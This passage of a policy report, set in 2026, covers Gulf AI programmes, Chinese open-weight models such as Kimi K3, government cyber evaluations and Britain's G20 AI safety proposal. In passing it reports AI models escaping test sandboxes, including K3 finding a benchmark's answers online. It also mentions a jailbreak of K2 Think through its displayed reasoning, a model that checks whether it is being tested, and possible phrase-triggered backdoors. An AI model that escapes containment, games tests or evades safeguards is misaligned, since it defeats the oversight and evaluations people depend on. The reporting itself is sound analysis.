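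TII later moved to smaller, more efficient models. The largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters, and TII reported that it matched open models twice its size. Training it took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly the same as the 3.8 × 10^24 used for Falcon 180B almost two years earlier. Both figures are below 40% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. China's Kimi K3 has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest Falcon-H1 model.

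Falcon runs on modest hardware, which makes it more useful as a fallback, and both the Emirati and Saudi models are designed to work well in Arabic. TII could probably train a larger model with enough of the new chips, but the state has put far more money into hosting American models than into competing with them.

One Emirati model also shows how hard it is to avoid Chinese technology. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. In January 2026 the university released a successor based on its own 70-billion-parameter model. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to scrutinise countries whose companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, much as they scrutinised countries that bought Huawei equipment. A Gulf government that relied on a Chinese model as a fallback might therefore annoy the United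 States, which supplies its chips.

### Safety rules and testing

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general law that requires developers to test frontier models or report dangerous capabilities. The UAE published an AI charter with twelve principles in 2024, and Saudi Arabia has ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI. Both countries have data protection laws. Dubai's international financial centre also has binding rules on AI systems that process personal data, but they apply only inside that zone.

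A Saudi draft law from April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under another country's law. This might reassure foreign customers, but it would leave Saudi regulators with less authority over some of the country's largest computing sites.

Gulf governments do little testing of AI models. No Gulf state was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which launched in November 2024, and none is known for publishing tests of dangerous capabilities, as Britain's AISI is. Riyadh hosts a centre for AI research and ethics under UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. TII helps run a public leaderboard for Arabic models, which is useful for choosing a translation tool but does not test whether a model can break into a network.

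Emirati companies have done slightly more. Like Mistral, G42 and TII signed the Seoul summit's safety promises in 2024. G42 then published a framework with thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities, but TII was not on METR's list of companies with such frameworks at the end of 2025. The frameworks are voluntary, and practice has been uneven. The security company Adversa AI got past K2 Think's safeguards within hours of its release, partly by reading the reasoning the model displayed.

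Both governments have supported general, non-binding statements on AI safety, signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and a ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024. The UAE also belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on technology supply chains. Neither country has prominently called for binding limits on frontier models, which is unsurprising because their plans depend on developers building more of them.

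### Do licence conditions make AI safer?

Supporters of the bargain argue that it spreads good security. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved organisations follow physical and cyber security rules, with regular audits, outside checks and supervision by both governments. If it works as described, it would make chips harder to smuggle and model weights harder to steal. A stolen frontier model would be dangerous everywhere, so this would also help people outside the Gulf. Without the bargain, the Gulf states might have used Chinese equipment with no American conditions.

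Outsiders cannot check the conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) favours the exports because they add to America's lead over China in computing power, and it discusses publicising the requirements as part of a clear roadmap. New Lines Institute (2026) also supports the partnership but sees a lack of long-term certainty about the rules against diversion.

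Supervision by both governments is also less independent than it sounds. The Emirati state would be supervising G42, a company that its own national security adviser controls. The UAE has no political parties and little independent press, so a whistleblower at G42 would have few places to take a complaint. Moving data centres underground or into mountains may be a sensible response to the threat from Iran, but it would also make them harder for outsiders to inspect.

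Where an American model is trained may not matter very much. The EU's rules for models sold in Europe and AISI's agreement with OpenAI would still apply to one trained in Abu Dhabi. The gap in oversight is wider for models that Emirati companies or agencies develop and use themselves. Since July the armed forces have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence, and no public rule requires them to have the resulting systems tested.

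The known conditions mostly cover who gets the chips and the technology, not how models behave. A data centre could pass every smuggling audit and still run an agent that escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's did in the United States. The American approval process has the same limitation. When a company in the UAE asks for licence-free chips, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and CAISI has no stated role.

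Washington could change this without a new treaty. G42's approval expires in April 2027, and the Commerce Department could renew it on condition that G42 lets CAISI or another outside body test its most capable models and publishes the results. Such tests could check G42's existing safety framework. The department would have less leverage over the Emirati government, whose approval has no expiry date.

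## Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

New data centres in Abu Dhabi or Finland can keep a country's AI services running through a cut-off only if the country has a model to run on them. The most capable downloadable models come from China. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and soon published its weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that a custom licence lets other organisations run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released its weights on 4 November.

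A government that has stored a copy of an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can also adapt the model to a particular task, that no data goes back to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or retire the copy. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, though still a form of dependence.

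### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 is easy to store, since at one byte per parameter it takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Running it is harder, because the whole model has to fit in the chips' fast memory. Moonshot AI built K3 from 896 parts called experts and designed it to use 16 at a time. This saves a lot of computation but very little memory, since the next word may need different experts.

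Moonshot recommends running its model on a cluster of at least 64 AI chips. Mistral borrowed $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia chips, or about $60,000 each. At that price, 64 chips would cost just under $4 million. They would draw 128 kilowatts, at 2 kilowatts per chip. A ministry could afford a cluster of this size, but it would not be enough to serve a whole government.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 180,000 officials on Japan's GENAI platform used 50,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and each chip processed 1,000 tokens a second. The platform would then need about 310 chips, costing roughly $19 million, and more chips at busy times. AI agents that work alone for hours use far more tokens. AISI allows 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network, as many as 2,000 of these officials would use in a day. A fallback sized for office work would therefore have little capacity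 left for finding software flaws.

The government also needs engineers to maintain the machines and control who uses them. Moonshot has published some of its own software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but that doesn't remove the need for staff. With a downloaded model, the government has to watch for misuse and update the safeguards itself, which the developer would do for a closed model.

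A hospital should test K3 before an emergency because the model does not always stay within its instructions. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Moonshot's warning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August K3 escaped from a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online.

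### The joint assessment of July 2026

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills before the weights were public. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards turning a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview.

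| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 (average) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But it does show that K3, which anyone can now download, can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it access.

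The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two bodies could run, and they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. As in the Mythos Preview tests, the simulated network had no defenders. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore overstates the gap between what an ordinary criminal could get from K3 and from an American model with its safeguards on.

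The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may explain K3's weak results. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few examples of such help to learn from.

### The gap at the end of 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight release, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and K3.1 Pro was still the best on 3 December, when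 the gap was 93 days.

Raschka's figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Developers may also have better unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer. Even so, K3.1 Pro scores higher on this index than Claude Fable 5, which the June order took offline.

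A gap of a few months matters less for short tasks than for long ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla thinks either kind is good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. That would cover most of what a ministry does with AI, such as summarising case files.

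The gap is wider for hacking, and therefore for finding security flaws before attackers do. In July AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI based its estimate on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

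The best closed models have improved much since K3's assessment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If AISI's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models still holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from this estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the biggest recent jumps.

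### Less hacking data in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot found that its new model became better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

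Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, and each model had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

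The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than K3. Finding a flaw takes much the same understanding as writing good code, so ordinary programming data probably taught the model much of this skill. An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, although K3.1 Pro would have been stronger without the cuts.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule allows Moonshot to publish capabilities that closed developers have already released, however dangerous they are. If OpenAI released a model that could bring down a power grid, Moonshot could publish a similar one a few months later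 without breaking the rule.

Moonshot published a comparison that other developers could copy. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office could ask for the same figures before a company releases open weights.

### Safeguards, recall and hidden behaviour

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests with classifiers and ban people who misuse it. AISI points out that nobody can impose these measures on every copy of an open-weight model. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

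A developer cannot repair or withdraw downloaded copies of a model either. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and every user of Fable 5 received it. If somebody finds a similar weakness in K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can fix its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. The European Commission's power to recall a model would have the same limit.

AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. For a few months, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Restrictions on allied access give defenders in allied countries less of that time. A British or Japanese bank that gets Mythos three months late may get it only shortly before attackers can download something comparable.

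Hidden behaviour is another concern. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data. ORF Middle East warns that an open licence does not remove hidden backdoors or bias, because the training data and methods remain secret. A government can stop a model from sending documents to Beijing by keeping its copy off the internet, but this would not stop the model from writing slightly insecure code or giving slanted answers about Taiwan. Testers can look for both, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase.

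American closed models could also have hidden behaviour, and their customers cannot inspect the weights. A government that fears backdoors has a better chance of finding them in K3 than in Claude, if it has researchers who can look for them.

The origin of a model can be unclear too. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Another American company, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own open model, Inkling. A ministry that bans Chinese models may still buy an American product built partly with one.

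### Who uses Chinese models

Many companies use these models because they are cheap. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese models handled over 45% of its weekly volume by April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024, according to OpenRouter figures cited by ORF Middle East. The delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune. At list prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

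Some public bodies in allied and partner countries have worked with Chinese models too, mainly for research. AISI has tested several, and the Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Think built it on an Alibaba model. These examples are not evidence that any European, British, Japanese or Gulf ministry or hospital relies on a Chinese model for its daily work. A government could keep a copy of K3.1 Pro for emergencies without telling anyone, since downloading it requires no contract with Moonshot.

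Open-weight models have already been useful for defence. Hugging Face used them to help fend off OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems in July, according to The Decoder.

### American and Chinese policy

In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin, and the president's science adviser accused it of distilling American models. The US government also debated a ban that summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla.

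An American ban on Chinese models could stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, from hosting them for customers, though a German ministry would still have any copy it had stored on its own machines. Most countries would run their fallback on American chips, so the US government could also ask an ally to give up Chinese models in return for a chip licence. A fallback is therefore safest on chips that the ally's government already owns, in a building it controls.

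On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The article adds that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. In this respect the draft is narrower than the American order of June.

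The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so a country that has downloaded K3.1 Pro could keep it. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but Beijing could still refuse a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft was proposed.

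The Chinese government has shown that it will use its authority over AI companies, even ones that have moved abroad. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had relocated from Beijing to Singapore. If someone used an open model to attack Chinese interests, that could lead to the restrictions Woodward and Rogoyski warn about. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and nobody replaced them, a stored copy of K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the frontier by December 2027.

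### Open-weight models from allied countries

Open-weight models from the United States and its allies would reduce this dependence on Beijing. Mistral and the UAE's Falcon programme already publish some. The strongest American one is Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December 2026. It scores about the same as Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, which puts it about six months behind the frontier and three months behind K3.1 Pro. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, less than half as many as Kimi K3, so it should need fewer chips.

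Ergo may be the better fallback for an allied government despite its lower score, because the US government has less reason to object to an ally running an American model. The ally would still depend on American companies for newer versions, and American companies have already lost the lead in open-weight models once. Meta pioneered these models before Chinese companies overtook it.

The argument against publishing more is that every release also helps attackers anywhere. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, answered in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that attackers who have the weights of a Mythos-level model also need software that lets it use tools and enough computing power to run it. The cost of 64 chips would stop many amateurs from running K3 themselves, but they can rent access cheaply from someone who has them, and a foreign intelligence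 service can buy the chips.

By 30 October, after a run of serious software flaws that became known as "Black October", Lambert was asking whether he had underestimated the danger (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He described Black October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also saw signs that defenders were coping, as more people joined the effort to patch the internet.

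Open models can also make AI safer because researchers can study their weights directly, as AISI's model transparency team does. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that releasing models able to give amateurs significant help in causing mass harm would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. But it also argues that open weights could reduce the larger risk of AI takeover by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. The harm and the benefit are both very hard to estimate, so comparing them is more useful for identifying what matters than for justifying the release of a particular model.

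Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in stages as evidence of safety accumulates. In assessing Inkling, the company mainly considered how much risk the model would add beyond that of existing open models. By this test, an allied model no more capable than K3.1 Pro adds little danger, since attackers can already download K3.1 Pro. Thinking Machines recognises that matching existing models does not prove that a new model is safe. A model could be weaker overall but more capable in a dangerous area, such as biology, so developers should test for each danger separately.

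The case for publishing is much weaker for models more advanced than those already available. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and possibly giving the weights of some only to verified users. Those users could include allied governments. For example, Anthropic could deposit an encrypted copy of an older Claude model with the British or Japanese government, for use only if access were cut off. The government would then have a fallback it had tested in advance, without the weights being made public.

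Such a copy would be a target for thieves, so the host would need very good security. The host would also need the US government's consent before the weights left the United States, and the government might refuse if it wanted to be able to cut off its allies.

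## Britain's G20 proposal and other agreements between governments

Allied governments need agreements to get advance warning of a cut-off or a say in how American developers test new models, because data centres and stored models can't provide either. The most ambitious plan for such an agreement comes from British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who wants the G20 (19 large economies plus the EU and the African Union) to adopt common safety principles while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out that this is still only a proposal.

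### From the UN speech to the Manchester Compact

Burnham presented the plan to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, promising to seek a single set of global principles and standards. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *Rise to this moment*). Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, but gave no details.

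*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham thought Britain could be an "honest broker" because of AISI's expertise and its ties with the EU, the United States and China. Two days after the speech, news broke that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI. This was a setback for Britain's bid, since AISI's testers are its main asset as a broker.

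On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four principles while speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists mostly of MPs who chair other House of Commons committees. One of them, Byrne (2026), published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a new letter in which AISI reported that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. AISI believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. Burnham added that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

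*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is the government's own statement of the proposal. The table lists its four principles, with details from the committee hearing, and the main questions they leave open.

| Principle | What Burnham proposes | What members would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How a developer would prove this |
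| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Which incidents count, and who receives the reports |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs | Who appoints the experts, and what they may see and publish |
| AI for good | Developers build AI for science and medicine and keep it from bad actors | Who decides which users are bad actors |

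Nobody can yet prove that a developer meets the first principle, on control, so a government could sign up to it in good faith without knowing whether its own companies comply. AISI wrote in its letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two days after the hearing, AISI published its finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considers whether it might be in a test.

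The fourth principle could make cut-offs easier to justify. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have given the same reason for the June order. None of the four principles guarantees access, so the United States could follow all of them and still cut off Britain. Taken literally, the fourth would also rule out publishing a powerful model's weights, since nobody can keep a published model from bad actors, and several allies may need such a model as a fallback.

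### Legal form and timetable

Burnham's announcement does not specify a legal form. The G20 has no court and cannot fine anyone. Its leaders make political promises, which each member may or may not carry out under its own laws.

AISI is due to publish draft standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham wants an agreement by the leaders' summit in November 2027, though he accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so the leaders could be discussing models several generations newer than the ones AISI has tested. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, warned in October that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months, which would be before the leaders' summit.

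A Politico analysis, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20. Brown brought the leaders together in London in 2009, after the financial crisis, and they set up the Financial Stability Board. The board coordinates standards for banks and markets and publishes reviews of how well members apply them. It cannot force a country to do anything, but many members have put the standards into law. AISI and similar bodies could coordinate standards for AI and review how well countries apply them.

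The comparison has a weakness, however. In 2009 the US government had just rescued its own banks and wanted stricter rules, and most large G20 members had big banks to supervise. In AI, two members have legal authority over nearly all the frontier developers, so the rest would be agreeing on rules for other countries' companies.

### What the United States, China, the EU and the labs want

Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says the president accepts some of the risks. Burnham has promised him a measured approach and borrowed Trump's own word, "guardrails". An agreement on reporting incidents looks the most achievable, because Trump's AI task force said in October that American developers must report theirs. The US government would find it much harder to accept independent experts inside American labs, especially if a foreign government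 chose them.

Britain could get other G20 leaders to adopt a text without the United States. In November 2025 the US government boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other leaders adopted a declaration anyway. But a Manchester Compact without American support would leave out the government that can compel Anthropic and OpenAI to act. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China.

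The Chinese government may prefer to write rules through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier proposed in July 2025 and which it wants to base in Shanghai. It has signed general statements, including one at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Letting foreign experts into Moonshot's offices would be a much bigger step than signing another statement.

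The EU would have to change the least because its AI Act already covers risk assessment, incident reports and outside testing. The risk for the EU is that a weak compact would let American companies argue that they already meet the world standard and that Europe's stricter rules are unnecessary.

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told MPs that even people in the labs were becoming worried about the speed of development and thought governments needed to intervene. This is his account of private conversations and does not commit the companies to anything. A developer can also support independent checks and still want to control what the evaluator publishes. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's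 evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

### Why the agreement comes before a British law

Burnham told the committee that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

There is a reasonable case for this order. If Britain alone required tests, a developer could stop selling a model there and lose only one medium-sized market, but it could not replace the markets it would lose if most of the G20 required the same tests. A common standard would also spare companies from repeating similar tests in every country. This order also lets Britain avoid a quarrel with Washington just after regaining AISI's access to new models.

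Many in Parliament want the government to move faster. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight and duties that match the risks of each system. The government replied on 20 November that existing specialist regulators would continue to play their part. Those regulators deal with matters such as data protection and consumer rights, so they can act against a bank that uses a biased model, but none is responsible for checking how a developer such as Anthropic trained the model. Burnham acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, his main legislation in this area, doesn't fully cover the problem.

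Waiting also weakens Britain's position in the talks, because Burnham is asking other governments to support independent checks that his own law does not require. Britain could pass a short act before 2027 that makes incident reports compulsory. The act would be easy to defend in Washington, given the task force's position, and would give other members a text to copy.

Britain's latest budget included £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has offered AISI's help to other countries. Smaller governments may value that offer more than the compact, because most of them have nobody who can test a frontier model.

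### The agreements that already exist

In 2024, the UN counted 118 countries, about three in five of its members, that belonged to none of the significant international AI initiatives of recent years. Only seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one (UN News, 2025). The UN has since held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, where the secretary-general asked for an agreement "worthy of global trust" that puts safety first (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The four arrangements below matter most to America's allies.

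| Agreement | Who has joined | What binds them | Access to models | Safety of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU, Japan and South Korea | A political declaration | Cooperation on supply, with no guarantee | Not its main purpose |
| Network of testing bodies | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan | Nothing legally | None | Shared methods and joint tests |
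| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan | International law, once a country ratifies | None | Protects human rights, with an exemption for national security |
| White House accord | AI companies | The companies' own promises | Cannot override a US order | Self-regulation |

**Pax Silica** covers the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and chips to data centres and models. The EU joined in late June 2026 after France initially opposed it, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The EU did not get the guarantee of access it had wanted.

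Membership in Pax Silica has not protected any country from American controls so far. Britain, Japan and Singapore had all signed before June, and the order on Claude made no exception for them. Brookings sees some value in Pax Silica but thinks middle powers end up in frameworks run by the United States because they have not built one of their own.

The network of government testing bodies began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their first joint exercise, they tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that every member could run without permission. The network has no right to see unreleased models, so each member gets only the access it can negotiate.

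The members could solve part of this problem by accepting each other's results. In September the White House wanted American testers to go first. If CAISI then had to share its full results with AISI and the Japanese institute, Britain and Japan would learn about a new model before its launch, and the developer would face one set of tests instead of three. But every member would depend on the judgement of an agency that reports to the US commerce secretary.

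The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess the risks it poses to them. The convention applies directly to public authorities and their contractors, while each country may choose how to deal with other companies. A committee of member countries reviews progress but cannot fine anyone.

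The convention does little about frontier models. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research and development done before release. The United States could have ratified it and still issued the June order.

In autumn 2026, Trump presided as AI companies signed what Butcher calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a form of self-regulation, in line with Trump's view that American developers should largely police themselves. Allied governments have no obvious way to enforce an accord between companies and a foreign president. The White House might cite it at the G20 as proof that a Manchester Compact is unnecessary.

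### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September, the day before Burnham's speech, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites capable AI systems that got around safeguards in tests. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the Finnish president's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, including Canada, South Africa and several EU members (Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*, 2026).

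Burnham did not sign and faced criticism for it. He replied that the G20 plan could include proposals from others, such as Norway's (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*). Not signing may have helped him with Trump, who had just rejected this kind of global scheme and would probably have seen a signature as support for it. On 12 November Britain and Norway issued their own statement on AI, covering computing power, defence, security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

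A declaration in Paris on 9 November went further in one respect, because large AI companies joined it along with governments and researchers. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. These promises overlap with much of what Burnham wants from the G20. Like the Hiroshima Process, the declaration depends on companies keeping their promises.

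### Guarantees of access

None of these agreements would stop another cut-off. Allies could separately ask the US government to promise not to cut off their access. The president could make that promise alone, but the next president could withdraw it. A published exemption in the export rules would be harder to withdraw, and a statute would be harder still. Developers would also have to agree to serve the allies, and the allies would have to agree to vet their own users.

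The United States set a precedent in defence in 2024, when it exempted most arms trade with Britain and Australia from its licence requirements after deciding that the two countries' export controls were comparable to its own. It kept a list of excluded technologies. A similar deal for AI might cover approved hospitals, banks and ministries in countries that keep models away from hostile states.

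Washington could gain from this, because allies with a reliable supply have less reason to adopt Chinese models or pay for rivals to American ones. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should ensure that both Washington and the labs benefit from its continued access. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that British AI hardware companies such as Fractile and OLIX could give Britain something to offer.

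A promise of equal treatment would be better than a guarantee of uninterrupted service, which could delay the withdrawal of an unsafe model. The US government could still take a model offline, but it would have to restore access for approved allied users on the same terms as for Americans. Under that rule, the 12 June cut-off could have gone ahead, and British and Japanese banks could have applied to join the list of exempt institutions on 26 June.

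If the United States refused even this, allies would at least know how much to spend on fallbacks. If it agreed and then broke its promise, they would have little legal recourse. Government contracts could help a little by requiring refunds and advance notice, but a developer would still obey an immediate order from its home government.

### Dutch machines and other supplies

The Netherlands seems to have the most leverage of any ally, because the most advanced chip plants depend on ASML's machines. In theory, the Dutch government could refuse to license new machines, or the maintenance of old ones, unless the United States guaranteed access to models or accepted safety tests.

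The Dutch could not do this alone for long. ASML's machines use German mirrors and lasers and a light source that the company develops in San Diego. The US government could block the American parts, and it already has rules covering foreign products made with American technology. The Dutch would want support from Germany and the rest of the EU, but the EU took some time even to agree to join Pax Silica. So far the Netherlands has mostly used this power to support US policy, by keeping the best machines out of China.

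A ban on new machines would also act slowly. Chip plants would keep running the machines they have, so the growth of computing power would slow over years, whereas an American order can cut off a model in an evening. A ban on maintenance would work faster, but it would hurt TSMC, whose chips Europe's planned gigafactories also need, so the Dutch would harm Taiwan, themselves and their allies to put pressure on Washington.

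A threat this costly is hard to believe in a dispute over 18 days of lost service, though it might be believable if the United States cut off all of Europe permanently. In ordinary times the Netherlands, like Japan, can more easily use its position to get the United States to consult it. American officials need Dutch cooperation on China, and the Dutch could ask for a written promise of consultation in return.

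### A treaty on the most dangerous development

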